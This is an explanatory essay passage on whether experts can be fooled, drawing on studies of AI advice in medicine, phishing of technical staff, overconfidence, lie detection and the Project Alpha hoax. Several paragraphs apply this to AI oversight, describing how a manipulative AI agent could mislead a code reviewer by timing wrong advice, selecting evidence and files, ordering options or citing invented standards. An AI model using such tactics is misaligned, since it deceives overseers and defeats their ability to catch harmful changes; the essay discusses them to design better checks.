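The X-ray study gives some reason to think that showing evidence can mislead people by itself. Participants saw a heatmap of the parts of the image that had influenced the AI's diagnosis before they saw the diagnosis. On images that showed an injury or disease, the heatmap lowered their accuracy from 66% to 58%.

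### Experts who ignore good advice

An expert can also fail by keeping a wrong answer when the AI has the right one. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a well-documented problem among professionals. It cites earlier research in which experienced radiologists were more likely to ignore correct AI advice, especially when it contradicted their first diagnosis.

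The clearest example is *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025). Most of its 223 participants came through the mailing list of the German dermatologists' association, and they averaged 15 years of experience. Each rated 24 photographs of skin lesions from "definitely benign" to "definitely malignant", saw an AI's rating on the same scale, and could then change their own. The researchers told them, correctly, that the AI was about 80% accurate.

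The dermatologists resisted 86% of the wrong advice they received when they were right, but still lost 82 right answers. They also turned down 90% of the correct advice they received when they were wrong, missing 1,245 chances to correct a mistake. Their accuracy rose by only about one percentage point, to 65%, even though the AI alone was right on 19 of the 24 lesions (79%).

More experienced dermatologists trusted the AI less, and lower trust was associated with rejecting more wrong advice but also more correct advice. Without the AI, dermatologists with more than five years' experience were right 64.1% of the time, compared with 63.5% for those with less. On this task, experience seems to have made dermatologists more confident and harder to sway without making them noticeably better at telling harmless lesions from dangerous ones. Need for cognition was associated with resistance to a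 persuasive AI in Jones and colleagues' experiments but made no clear difference here, perhaps because the AI gave no argument to think about.

The scoring may exaggerate the problem a little. Ratings near the middle of the scale counted as wrong, so a dermatologist could move towards correct advice and still be marked wrong. But the average adjustment was only about a tenth of the distance to the AI's rating.

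Fatigue may also be part of why people reject advice. Wolczynski and colleagues had people make a series of personal finance decisions with an AI adviser whose advice was always appropriate. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about finance accepted less of the advice as the decisions went on. The decline was smaller when the AI advised on only some of the decisions, apparently because people had fewer recommendations to compare with their own judgment. The participants were not finance professionals, but an expert overseer who assesses every suggestion an AI makes could tire in the same way and reject sound warnings about code she had already decided to approve.

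### Weighing the two errors

Three of the studies report enough to compare both errors.

| Study | Resistance to incorrect advice | Uptake of correct advice | Right answers lost | Corrections missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Küper and colleagues, skin lesions | 86% | 10% | 82 | 1,245 |
| Hedman and colleagues, eardrums | 46% | 51% | 174 | 746 |
| Chanda and colleagues, dermatology questions | 65% | 64% | 17 | 61 |

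Missed corrections outnumber lost answers in every row, mainly because each AI was right far more often than it was wrong. The sum of the two percentages roughly shows how well people told good advice from bad. Someone who ignored all advice, always followed it or tossed a coin to decide would average 100, so only a higher total suggests that people could tell the difference. The totals in the table are 96, 97 and 129.

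By this measure, only the physicians who could read the AI's sources were clearly discerning. The sources left them open to some wrong answers but probably helped on balance. This comparison is only suggestive because the tasks differed, and the eardrum doctors' total is low partly because the AI's three errors were on hard photographs. Even on the eardrum task, the total rose from about 90 for the students to about 112 for the most experienced doctors.

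Whether an employer should prefer resistant experts like the lesion dermatologists depends on how often the AI is wrong when it and the expert disagree. Suppose the AI is right in 800 of 1,000 disagreements and the expert is right in the other 200. At the dermatologists' rates, experts would give up 29 right answers and miss 720 corrections. At the rates of the physicians who saw citations, they would give up 71 and miss 285. The more resistant group would keep 42 more right answers but miss over 430 more corrections, so it is the better choice only if following wrong advice does at least ten times as much harm as ignoring good advice.

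If the AI is right in only 200 of the 1,000 disagreements, the resistant group makes fewer mistakes overall (about 295, compared with 355). Resistance is therefore better when the AI is usually wrong or when one wrong approval could be disastrous. Both conditions may hold for an overseer who suspects manipulation, though neither normally does for a doctor using a good diagnostic tool.

People who resist wrong advice well can also make poor use of correct advice. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (Liu, 2026) reanalysed data from five earlier studies. In one, on judging art, the people whose performance suffered least from misleading advice tended to do worse when the advice was correct. An employer who tests overseers only with wrong advice could therefore choose the people least likely to follow advice, even when it is correct.

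### Checking without the AI's help

Expertise seems to protect people most when they can answer the question without relying on anything the AI supplied. A neuroradiologist who knows what a normal loop in an artery looks like can examine the scan and dismiss a false alarm, but a physician who half remembers a treatment guideline is less able to judge a relevant-looking extract. Fan and colleagues' participants were much better at spotting wrong answers when they relied on their own knowledge than when they relied on the AI's explanation. Knowing about AI doesn't seem to replace this ability, since in one trial that Sánchez reviews, wrong advice misled even physicians trained in AI literacy.

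Being able to check an AI's work doesn't protect professionals who don't look closely. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an eye-tracking study published in July 2026. When an AI failed to flag a cancer, the median share of cancers that readers found fell from 71% to 39%, and they looked at the images less often and for less time. Dratsch's radiologists were given a wrong suggestion that they could have questioned, but here the AI misled readers by giving them no reason to look closely.

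A deliberate manipulator could exploit these weaknesses much more than a faulty tool does. In the lesion study, the AI's errors were chosen at random, regardless of difficulty, so many of them must have been in cases where the dermatologist was sure of the answer. A manipulator would give wrong advice where the expert was unsure, and its accuracy elsewhere would give it the kind of good record that the 2023 experiment created artificially with ten correct suggestions in a row.

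A manipulative AI could also supply better false evidence. In the citation study, the assistant gave wrong answers in 48 cases where a physician had already answered correctly, and about half of those wrong answers happened to come with a passage that seemed to support them. If all 48 had, and physicians had still resisted 35% of such answers, they would have given up about 31 correct answers instead of 17. A manipulator could choose passages that seemed to support its answer and, unlike the assistant in the study, add more when the physician objected.

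A software engineer reviewing test results that an AI agent selected is in much the same position as the physicians reading cited passages. Her expertise can help, but the agent controls the evidence she works from. If it also chooses which files to point her to, she may never look at the one with the fault, even if she would have spotted it easily.

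## Why do security professionals fall for phishing?

Phishing means sending messages that appear to come from a legitimate sender, usually to steal a password or get harmful software onto a computer. It is the closest everyday parallel to an AI manipulating its overseer. A phisher picks a story the reader is likely to believe, unlike the AI errors in the medical experiments, which weren't aimed at any particular doctor. People who work in computing have learned to expect phishing, but in most workplace tests they have clicked about as often as their colleagues. The most likely reason is that people who know about phishing don't always think of it when a message arrives.

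An overseer should be harder to fool than the target of a phishing email, who is usually trying to get on with other work and doesn't know who is really writing. The overseer's job is to check, and she knows she is dealing with an AI. But an AI agent can know a great deal about her work and answer her doubts, while most phishing emails are a single message from a stranger.

### Technical staff in F-Secure's field test

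The best-known comparison comes from F-Secure, a cybersecurity company with a commercial interest in the subject. *Insight from a large-scale phishing study* (Connor, 2022) describes how the company sent one of four mock phishing emails to each of 82,402 people in four organisations. Only two of the organisations had departments called IT or DevOps (the staff who build and run software systems). The table shows how many people clicked.

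| | DevOps | IT | Whole organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One organisation | 26% | 24% | 25% |
| The other | 30% | 21% | 11% |

Technical staff weren't noticeably better at reporting the email as suspicious either. In the first organisation, IT ranked third and DevOps sixth out of nine departments for reporting it. In the second, DevOps ranked twelfth and IT fifteenth out of 16. Some technical staff may have recognised the email and clicked out of curiosity, but if many had done so, their departments should have reported it more often than others.

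In these results, technical staff did no better than their colleagues and sometimes did worse, but this doesn't show that technical knowledge makes people easier to fool. The results cover only two organisations, and Connor's summary gives no department sizes, so the gap in the second could come from a few people. It could also depend on which email they received. According to SecurityBrief UK, 22% of recipients clicked on a mock human resources announcement about holiday, compared with 16% for a request to help with an invoice. Also, most people in IT and DevOps are not security specialists.

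### Independent comparisons

*Phishing in Organizations* (2021) reports on a company that sent eight mock phishing emails to each of 14,733 employees over 15 months. Office staff who used computers all day did not differ significantly in how often they clicked from employees who rarely used one. Branch workers who mostly used a single program clicked most. This fits F-Secure's result, but the researchers grouped IT staff with marketers and accountants, so it is better evidence about using computers than about understanding them. In a smaller but more direct test, a thesis on 430 people, Pavlica (2025) expected IT staff to do better but found no significant difference between job roles.

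Diaz, Sherman and Joshi partly disagree in *Phishing in an Academic Community* (2018). They sent three phishing emails, each to a different group of 450 students at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County. The table shows how many of those who opened each email clicked its link.

| Email | Arts, humanities and social sciences | Natural sciences and mathematics | Engineering and IT |
|---|---|---|---|
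| A PayPal bill for something they hadn't bought | 74% | 55% | 20% |
| A $100 prize linked to the university's spring festival | 95% | 83% | 74% |
| A threat to close their university account | 68% | 49% | 22% |

Engineering and IT students were much harder to fool with the emails about a bill and an account threat, but three-quarters of them clicked on the one about a prize. They had the same technical knowledge each time. The prize email referred to a real festival that was about to happen, so it may have seemed too ordinary to examine.

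Diaz and colleagues also found that students who said they understood phishing had clicked far more often (80%) than those who had only heard of it (42%) or hadn't (28%). This may not mean that knowledge backfires, because the students answered after the researchers had told them about the experiment. Only 39% of those invited replied, and students who had just fallen for a phishing email may have been keener to reply or more likely to have looked up what phishing was.

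In *Different Seas, Different Phishes* (2025), Braun, Hörnemann and colleagues, some of whom work for a security company, studied 36 mostly German-speaking organisations. Staff in knowledge-based services clicked on 13% of mock phishing emails, compared with 7% in manufacturing. However, the organisations received different emails, and the study didn't separate IT staff from production and operations.

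Its figures for departments show that a raw click rate can be misleading. Sales and marketing staff clicked on 14% of emails and finance and administration staff on 7%, mostly because sales and marketing opened 53% of the emails and finance only 22%. Among emails that people opened, the click rate was about 26% in sales and 30% in finance.

*Human Cognition Through the Lens of Social Engineering Cyberattacks*, a research review, describes work by Kumaraguru and colleagues in which experts considered more warning signs than other people did and relied less on a website's appearance, which is easy to fake. Technical knowledge therefore probably helps people examine a suspicious message, but the workplace tests suggest that they often don't examine it.

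### Surveys of IT leaders

News reports often cite surveys in which most IT leaders admit clicking on a phishing link. In Arctic Wolf's *Human Risk Behavior Snapshot* (2025), 65% of 855 IT and security leaders said they had, compared with 50% of 855 other employees. ITPro's *77% of security leaders say they'd fire staff who fall for phishing* concluded that security leaders were "the worst offenders".

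The survey can't support that. It has the same flaw as judging gullibility by who becomes a fraud victim, because it asked whether people had ever clicked but not how many phishing emails they had received. Suppose an IT leader has a 5% chance of clicking on each phishing email and has received 20 of them, while another employee has a 10% chance and has received seven. Their chances of having clicked at least once are:

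IT leader: 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

other employee: 1 − 0.90⁷ ≈ 52%

These invented numbers nearly reproduce the survey's result, even though the IT leader is half as likely to fall for any one email.

The survey also relies on people remembering a click and admitting to it, and security leaders may be better at realising afterwards that an email was phishing. The two groups were asked different questions, as only the leaders' version asked about clicking "unintentionally". The leaders were all directors or executives and the other employees were middle and senior managers, so the survey compares two kinds of manager. CIO Dive (2025) also notes that Arctic Wolf sells security software. The survey is decent evidence that many people in senior IT jobs have been caught at some point, but very weak evidence that they are easier to catch than other employees.

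### Messages that fit the day's work

NIST, the American standards institute, spent several years trying to understand why its own staff clicked on phishing emails. *User Context* (Greene, Steves and colleagues, 2018) reports on 15 phishing exercises between 2012 and 2016 in a unit of about 70 people, whose jobs ranged from paying invoices to radiation safety. Click rates ran from 1.6% to 49.3%. The lowest figure is misleading because a spam filter had caught that email, but the other rates still varied widely. Staff turnover was under 9% a year, so the people can't have changed enough to explain the variation.

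The email that caught nearly half the staff imitated a real attack the institute had just suffered. Another, which caught 44%, accused the reader of breaking the institute's internet policy. A parcel notice unrelated to the institute caught 29% the first time, 12% the second and 8% the third.

In 2016 the researchers began asking people why they had or hadn't clicked. That year's most successful email was a request to pay an overdue invoice, and 15 of 73 people clicked. Most of the clickers who replied handled payments or contracts, and a real unpaid invoice had recently caused trouble in the unit. They worried about what would happen if they didn't respond. People who hadn't clicked worried about viruses, and many had been suspicious from the start because invoices weren't part of their job.

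Greene and colleagues conclude that people interpret an email in light of their current work. They notice reassuring details, such as a government address, when the email fits that work, and misspellings when it doesn't. Knowing their work can also help people spot a fake. One person who managed two projects noticed that the invoice number didn't match either project's series and that real invoices never arrived in that file format.

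This evidence is informal, and only 22 clickers replied across the three exercises. They were explaining their decision after learning it was a mistake, and few if any were security specialists. But larger studies also suggest that people are more likely to click when an email fits their situation. Braun and colleagues found that people clicked on 10% of emails tailored to their organisation and 7% of generic ones. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) describes an experiment on 7,225 undergraduates in which 37% fell for an email threatening their course registration, compared with an average of 13% across all the emails.

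Security staff are probably no different from other employees, except that different phishing messages seem plausible in their work. A warning about a failed login or an expiring certificate would puzzle an accountant, but a systems administrator may be expecting one.

### Knowing about phishing without thinking of it

In *How Experts Detect Phishing Scam Emails*, Wash (2020) interviewed 21 IT experts about phishing emails they had caught in their own inboxes. The experts first read each one as ordinary email, until some feature, usually a link prompting them to do something, made them realise it might be phishing. They then looked for technical proof, and once they had it they deleted or reported the email.

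On this account, an expert's technical knowledge doesn't help until the second step. Wash (2021) later added that most people he interviewed knew about phishing in general, and that the hard part was remembering it at the right moment. Email is full of odd details that turn out to be harmless, so one more is easy to dismiss. People who were good at noticing phishing could recall specific incidents. The experts described only their successes, though, so the interviews can't show where the process goes wrong when experts miss a phishing email.

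Two other findings support the idea that remembering to look for phishing is the weak point. In *It's the deceiver and the receiver*, people who knew they were looking for phishing correctly classified about three-quarters of both phishing and genuine emails. In *Phishing in Organizations*, a third of the employees saw a short warning above each mock email saying that it looked suspicious, a third saw a detailed warning listing the reasons, and a third saw no warning. The group without warnings clicked 3,964 times, compared with 1,427 for the short warning and 1,289 for the detailed one. Since the short warning gave people almost no information about the email, most of the benefit seems to have come from the reminder to be suspicious.

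Permanent suspicion isn't a realistic alternative, because attacks are rare. Greene and colleagues cite an estimate by the security company Symantec that one in 131 emails sent in 2016 was malicious. Suppose a reader is as accurate as the people who were looking for phishing, and gets 131 emails of which one is malicious:

genuine emails she wrongly suspects: 130 × 0.25 ≈ 33

chance that she catches the malicious one: 75%

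Only about one in 44 of her suspicions would be right. The true figure would probably be lower, because filters remove many malicious emails. After a few weeks of false alarms, sensible people, including security staff, become less suspicious. This may help explain why *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025), an eight-month trial with more than 19,500 healthcare employees, found that phishing training offered limited value.

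### Workload, habit and exposure

Time pressure makes people less likely to take a second look at an email. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* summarises research by Williams, Hinds and Joinson (2018), who analysed nine mock phishing emails sent to about 62,000 British public employees and asked employees what made them vulnerable. The influences they identified included routines and mental pressure at work. In the first five minutes of F-Secure's test, more than three times as many people clicked as reported the email. Reports outnumbered clicks only after half an hour, presumably because believing an email takes less time than deciding that it is false.

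Habit has a similar effect. People who constantly get prompts to log in again or confirm something learn to respond without reading them, since nearly all are genuine. Technical staff may get more of these prompts than anyone else, which would help to explain why their knowledge doesn't protect them. None of the workplace tests measured this directly.

Technical staff may also face more attacks. Connor told Help Net Security that attackers may target them for their privileged access. Among people who clicked in F-Secure's test, those in technical departments more often said they had noticed phishing before, though they may just have believed they were better at spotting it. More attacks give each person more chances to click. In *Phishing in Organizations*, people clicked on only 5.7% of the emails, but 32% of employees clicked at least once in eight attempts. However, exposure can't explain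 the click rates in F-Secure's test, because the test didn't depend on how many real attacks people received.

### How Troy Hunt lost a mailing list

Troy Hunt runs Have I Been Pwned, a website that tells people whether their details have appeared in a data breach. When he is home in Australia, he talks about scams on the radio every Monday. On a trip to London in March 2025, he typed his password into a fake page the morning after he spent a couple of hours with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre discussing logins that resist phishing.

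Troy Hunt published his account, *A Sneaky Phish Just Grabbed my Mailchimp Mailing List*, 34 minutes after the first warning email. The phishing message appeared to come from Mailchimp, the service he used to send his newsletter, and made him think he wouldn't be able to send it. It was worrying enough to act on but not dramatic enough to look like a scam. He had recognised many similar emails before, but this time he was badly jet-lagged.

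He first read the email on his phone, which didn't show the sender's full address. By the time he moved to his computer, where the address was plainly wrong, he had already decided to log in. He entered his password on the page, then the one-time code meant to protect the account. When the page froze, he realised what had happened and changed his password, but an automated system had already copied about 16,000 subscribers' records.

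Hunt should have stopped when his password manager, which fills in passwords only on websites it recognises, left the boxes empty. He explains that this was not unusual, because many companies let customers register at one web address and log in at another. He was right, so he had an innocent explanation for the best evidence that the page was fake. A less technical user might have been just as likely to carry on, but probably for a worse reason.

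He was also used to logging in to Mailchimp on every visit. He thinks the request would have looked odd if the site had normally kept him logged in. Nearly every mechanism from the workplace studies appears in this incident: the message fitted his work, he was tired, he usually had to ignore the warning sign, and the action was routine. Ignorance clearly wasn't the cause, but this is one man's explanation after the fact, and it can't show how much each factor mattered.

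Hunt's knowledge was useful once he became suspicious. He understood the attack within moments, secured the account and told his subscribers. But the attacker still got the list, because the attack needed only a few seconds of misplaced trust.

### Fake colleagues for security researchers

Some attackers use security experts' interests to deceive them. Google's Adam Weidemann described one such campaign in *New campaign targeting security researchers* (2021), attributing it to a group backed by the North Korean government. The group invented researchers with social media profiles and a blog about software vulnerabilities, then asked real researchers to collaborate. The blog included guest posts by real researchers who didn't know whom they were helping. The group broke into some targets' computers after they accepted files or just visited the blog.

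An invitation like this would mean nothing to most people. It appealed to researchers because they were experts and because sharing work with strangers is normal in their profession. Expertise did help several viewers notice that a video on the group's account showed a faked result, but judging the technical work was a different task from asking who had sent it and why. The approach evidently seemed worth repeating, since Google's *Active North Korean campaign targeting security researchers* (2023) reports a new campaign, probably by the same people. Google doesn't say how many researchers ignored the invitations, so neither campaign shows whether experts are easier to deceive than anyone else.

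### From the inbox to the approval queue

An AI agent trying to mislead a code reviewer would have better material than a phisher. It may have read the bug reports she is working on, so it could present a harmful change as the repair she asked for yesterday. The better it knew her speciality, the more natural its story could be. If it asked for her approval 50 times a day and 49 of the requests were harmless, she would also learn to approve them quickly, much as Hunt had learned to log in again.

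Checking is an overseer's job, which gives her one advantage. In the test, the people who knew they were looking for phishing did fairly well, but even they sought more information about only 8% of the phishing emails. An overseer who hasn't seen a deceptive request in six months is more like an ordinary employee with a full inbox.

The more careful NIST staff then checked the emails against other sources, which is easier to copy than their suspicion. When the overdue invoice arrived from a colleague they didn't know, several looked her up in the staff directory and found that she didn't exist. When they got an email about a new voicemail, others checked the light on their phone. These checks took no technical skill and relied on sources the sender didn't control. The code reviewer can do the same by opening the original bug report instead of reading the agent's description of it.

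Even that depends on her remembering to look. Hunt's remedy was the passkey, a login that works only on the genuine website, so a tired person can't give it to a fake one. Some approvals could work the same way. If the software won't remove a safety check until an independent test has passed, the agent can't get the check removed just by convincing the reviewer.

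## Do experts know when they are being fooled?

A reviewer can't check everything, so she checks most carefully where she feels unsure. This works only if she feels unsure where she is likely to be wrong. Experts generally have a better sense of what they know than beginners do, but when they are wrong, they tend to be at least as confident as beginners who are wrong. People who merely feel like experts can be worse off, because they sometimes think they recognise things that don't exist. Many overseers never find out whether they were right, and confidence seems most trustworthy in experts who find out soon.

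### Three kinds of overconfidence

Calibration is the match between how confident a person is and how often they are right. When a well-calibrated reviewer says she is 70% sure, she is right about 70% of the time. In *Same or Not the Same?*, Frank, Wacker and Ranft measured all three forms of overconfidence by giving 2,867 employees of a pharmaceutical company a 20-question quiz on information security.

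| Form | Meaning | Employees who showed it | Their average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overestimation | Thinking you did better than you did | 52% | Expected 15.3 right answers, got 11.6 |
| Overplacement | Thinking you rank higher than you do | 48% | Put themselves 29th out of 100, came 58th |
| Overprecision | Being too sure that your belief is accurate | 24% | Felt 86% sure when 67% was justified |

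Each row averages only the employees who showed that form, so the gaps would be smaller across the whole company. Researchers also measure overprecision by asking for ranges. If an engineer is 90% sure that each of her ten ranges contains the true figure, about nine should. If only five do, her ranges are too narrow.

An expert can be overconfident in one way and too modest in another. In *Are experts overconfident?* (2023), a review, Sanchez and Dunning found that experts tend to underrate how they rank against other people, although few studies have looked at this. Perhaps experts assume that what is easy for them is easy for everyone.

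### Confident when right and when wrong

*Metaknowledge of Experts Versus Nonexperts* (Han and Dunning, 2024) compared the confidence of experts and non-experts in climate science, psychological statistics and investment. Experts were less overconfident overall and more confident in their correct answers, but they were at least as confident as non-experts in their wrong answers. The Templeton Foundation's *The Overconfidence Game* attributes the experts' lower overall overconfidence to their getting more answers right.

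Invented numbers show how both can be true.

| | Beginner | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers out of 100 | 60 | 80 |
| Average confidence when right | 75% | 88% |
| Average confidence when wrong | 70% | 75% |
| Average confidence overall | 73% | 85% |
| Overconfidence | 13 points | 5 points |

The expert is better calibrated and makes half as many mistakes, so she is the better choice for most work. But if both of them asked a colleague for a second opinion whenever they were less than 72% sure, the beginner's typical mistake would get checked and the expert's wouldn't. A manipulative AI needs only one wrong approval, and how sure the expert feels gives her little warning of which approval is wrong.

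### Feeling like an expert

Some people feel they know a subject better than they do. In *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds* (2015), Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning asked people how well they knew a subject and how familiar they were with terms from it, including some the researchers had invented. Claiming to know an invented term is called overclaiming. The British Psychological Society's summary covers five studies with 570 people.

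People who thought highly of their own financial knowledge claimed to know more of the financial terms that researchers had invented, regardless of how much they actually knew. The pattern was specific to each subject, so people who felt knowledgeable about biology overclaimed about biology in particular. Warning people that some terms were made up didn't remove the link, which suggests they weren't just trying to look good.

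One of the experiments also tested whether feeling knowledgeable makes people claim knowledge they don't have. The researchers gave some people an easy geography quiz, which made them feel knowledgeable, and others a hard one. *Overclaiming* (Bownds, 2015) reports that those who took the easy quiz then claimed to be more familiar with places that don't exist.

Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning (2024), in *Does expertise protect against overclaiming false knowledge?*, pooled 17 of their studies and found that people who actually knew more about a topic overclaimed less. This protection was strongest among people who considered themselves experts, who are otherwise the most likely to overclaim. Comparisons of experts and novices in medicine and developmental psychology showed the same pattern, but the researchers call the protection modest. The same team ran the original studies and the follow-up,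 so this is not an independent replication.

The follow-up also found that knowledgeable people decided more automatically whether they recognised a term, while less knowledgeable people deliberated more and may have talked themselves into finding it familiar. So if an AI agent justifies a change by citing a security standard that doesn't exist, a reviewer who wonders whether she has heard of it should look it up, because thinking longer could convince her that she has.

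### Knowing about AI

In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) found weak evidence that people who understand AI better judge their AI-assisted work less accurately. They asked 246 Americans to solve 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test, using ChatGPT at least once on each. Participants got 13.0 right on average but thought they had got 16.5. An earlier group of 3,543 people averaged 9.5 without AI, so ChatGPT probably helped the participants.

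One reason for the overestimate may be that participants thought too highly of the AI. They guessed that ChatGPT would have got 17.7 right on its own, but it averaged 13.7. They also felt almost as sure of their wrong answers (77 out of 100) as of their right ones (82). *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) offers another explanation: AI lets novices produce work that looks like an expert's, so people can no longer judge how much they understand by the quality of their work.

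Participants rated their own AI literacy on three scales. Those who rated their technical understanding higher overestimated their results more, with a correlation of 0.21. Based on the paper's figures, a person one standard deviation above average on that scale would overestimate by about 4.3 questions, compared with 3.5 for the average participant. The other two scales, critical appraisal and practical use, had no clear link with the error.

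Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* quotes Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, as saying that "higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence". That claim is stronger than the data allow. People who rate their knowledge generously may also rate their test results generously, which would produce the correlation even if AI knowledge didn't cause overconfidence. Participants also filled in the literacy questionnaire after the test, so feeling that they had done well could have raised their ratings of their AI knowledge.

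Other research gives good reason to distrust such ratings. *How to Assess AI Literacy* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports a mismatch between self-rated and objectively measured AI literacy. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), students' ratings of their AI skills didn't predict how well they managed an AI during a science task or how well they did on the task. The result from Fernandes and colleagues therefore applies more to people who think they understand AI than to people who do, much as overclaiming depends on feeling expert.

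The tendency of people using AI to overestimate their own performance is better established than its link with AI knowledge. *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence* (Dolan, 2025) describes the team's second study, in which 452 people worked either with or without AI and could earn a bonus for estimating their score correctly. Those who used AI still overestimated their scores.

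But using AI doesn't always have this effect. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 people predicted their score on a six-question final test, and on average guessed too low. The group that worked without AI underestimated by 0.93 questions and the basic AI group by 0.53. The differences between the study's five groups were small enough to be due to chance.

### Seeing bias in other people

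People tend to think they are less biased than others, which psychologists call the bias blind spot. To measure it, researchers describe a bias and ask people to rate how much they show it and how much the average person does. Mandel, Collins and colleagues used a scale from 1 to 7 in *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot*. Someone who gives herself a 3 and the average person a 5 has a blind spot of 2.

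West, Meserve and Stanovich (2012), in *Cognitive sophistication does not attenuate the bias blind spot*, found that more cognitively able people had blind spots that were no smaller and, if anything, larger. The finding became popular as proof that clever people are more biased. But *The New Yorker article on cognitive biases*, a post on the rationality forum LessWrong, points out that West and colleagues say most biases are weaker in more able people and the blind spot is an exception.

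Actual differences in bias don't seem to explain why abler people think themselves less biased, because people's performance on West's bias problems was mostly unrelated to the size of their blind spot. People with no blind spot were no better at avoiding the biases. So a reviewer who admits that she is biased may be no harder to mislead than one who denies it.

The questionnaire might create part of the blind spot. Someone who has just rated herself and then rates the average person may assume that the researcher expects a different number. Mandel and colleagues considered such conversational cues as one of three possible explanations, along with ability and people's reliance on introspection.

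### Police officers and philosophers

Detecting lies is part of the job for police officers and judges, but they don't seem to do it better than other people. Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, pooled studies from 206 documents in which 24,483 people tried to tell lies from truths without special training or equipment. They were right 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They identified 61% of truths and 47% of lies, which means they believed 53% of the lies:

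d′ = z(0.61) − z(0.53) = 0.28 − 0.08 ≈ 0.2

For comparison, the more reflective readers in Sultan and colleagues' headline studies had a d′ of about 1.5. In Bond and DePaulo's 20 comparisons of professionals with lay people, the average difference was close to zero. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011), another set of meta-analyses, also reports no expert advantage, and little difference between individuals in how well they detect lies.

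The paper considers two reasons why people are poor at detecting lies. They may look for the wrong signs, such as apparent incompetence, which they strongly associate with lying. Or liars may give few useful signs, in which case practice would teach professionals very little. Many professionals also never find out for certain whether a particular person lied to them, so they may be unable to correct bad habits.

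Most of the people in these studies had to decide whether a stranger sounded honest. An overseer reading an AI's explanation has no face or voice to judge, but she can often check what the AI says against a record, which may be more useful.

Philosophers provide a test of expertise in reasoning itself. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, gave professional philosophers and two comparison groups pairs of moral scenarios in different orders. Some concerned the difference between causing harm and allowing it, and others whether bad luck makes someone more blameworthy. The order shouldn't matter, but it changed the philosophers' judgments about as much as the other groups'. It also substantially changed which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards.

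The same researchers found this again in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection* (2015), using the trolley problem, about whether to sacrifice one person to save several, and a choice between ways of fighting a disease. They varied the wording as well as the order. For example, a programme that saves 200 of 600 people can also be described as one in which 400 die. Philosophers were as easily swayed as academics from other fields.

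Making people wait and encouraging them to consider other versions of the scenario didn't reduce the order effects. The effects were no smaller among people who already knew the problems, said their opinions were stable, or claimed expertise on those issues. Later studies have confirmed the order effects, according to Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2021).

These scenarios have no agreed right answers, so the experiments show that philosophers' judgments are unstable, not that they are wrong. An AI agent could still try to exploit this instability without stating anything false. The agent chooses the order in which a reviewer sees her options, so it could put a reckless option first to make a merely risky one look sensible.

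### Project Alpha

In 1979 James McDonnell, chairman of the aircraft company McDonnell-Douglas and a believer in the paranormal, gave Washington University in St. Louis $500,000 for a psychical research laboratory. Its director, Peter Phillips, was interested in people who seemed to bend metal with their minds. Two magicians, Steve Shaw and Mike Edwards, aged 18 and 17 when the project began, volunteered as subjects. They were secretly working with James Randi, a magician who exposed false claims of psychic powers.

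The two young men did everything by trickery, and simple misdirection was often enough. *Project Alpha (hoax)*, an encyclopedia article, describes one test in which they tried to influence a fuse with their minds. The staff then passed a rising current through the fuse until it blew. After a few trials, the men seemed remarkably able to control when it blew. The experiments took more than 160 hours, according to The Skeptic's Dictionary's *Project Alpha*.

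Randi offered the laboratory advice on preventing fraud but doubted that the staff would take it. Phillips describes what happened next in *The Project Alpha Papers* (2015), an archive he assembled. In August 1981 the laboratory presented its results and a videotape to other parapsychologists. Phillips says the tape began with a statement that the staff weren't claiming to have found genuine powers and wanted advice. By then the staff had heard a rumour that the pair were tricksters. After discussing the results with Randi, they added words such as "apparently" to their written report.

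The staff took Randi's advice that summer. Michael Thalbourne joined as principal researcher in late 1981 and directed experiments with strict controls, and the psychic effects disappeared. The laboratory stopped working with the pair in 1982. Randi revealed the hoax to the press in January 1983.

The Skeptic's Dictionary says the conjurors fooled the scientists for four years, which doesn't fit Phillips's account. Phillips has an obvious interest in making his laboratory look better, but the laboratory had reported its controlled experiments at a conference in August 1982, five months before Randi's announcement. This supports his claim that the staff had changed their methods by the time of the conference. Phillips says Randi told him in a letter that he felt no obligation to mention those experiments.

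Scientific training prepares people for faulty instruments, random error and their own mistaken theories, but not for subjects who cheat when the experimenter looks away. Phillips planned to give the subjects freedom at first, see what they could do and tighten the controls later. That would be a sensible way to look for a rare natural effect, but it gave the conjurors the freedom they needed to deceive him. Randi had the relevant expertise because he knew how people fake such effects.

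Martin Gardner, a writer and sceptic, thought the laboratory should have suspected its subjects from the start and used hidden cameras. Phillips replied that treating them so disrespectfully would have caused trouble with the university's ethics committee. Another commentator, Louis Lasagna, said he would rather be wrong occasionally than miss a real miracle. Their disagreement was partly about whether it is worse to accept a false claim or to reject a true one.

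Project Alpha can't show that scientists are easier to fool than other people, because nobody had the same conjurors spend 160 hours with non-scientists. The laboratory was also unusual because a believer had founded it to look for psychic effects. And people still tell the story because the hoax worked; few would have heard of it if the staff had caught Shaw and Edwards in the first week.

Other scientists have a mixed record of investigating séances. The Skeptic's Dictionary recounts how the chemist William Crookes judged the knocking sounds at a séance to be genuine, although the sisters who produced them later confessed to cracking their toe joints. Michael Faraday investigated moving séance tables in 1853 and concluded that the sitters were pushing them without realising it. Both men were distinguished scientists, so scientific ability alone can't explain why only Crookes was fooled.

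### Experts who find out the answer

Weather forecasters are the classic example of well-calibrated experts. It rains on roughly 70% of the days when they forecast a 70% chance of rain. They make the same kind of forecast every day, state it as a probability, and find out the next day whether it rained. Police officers judging lies rarely get feedback like this, and philosophers judging moral dilemmas never do.

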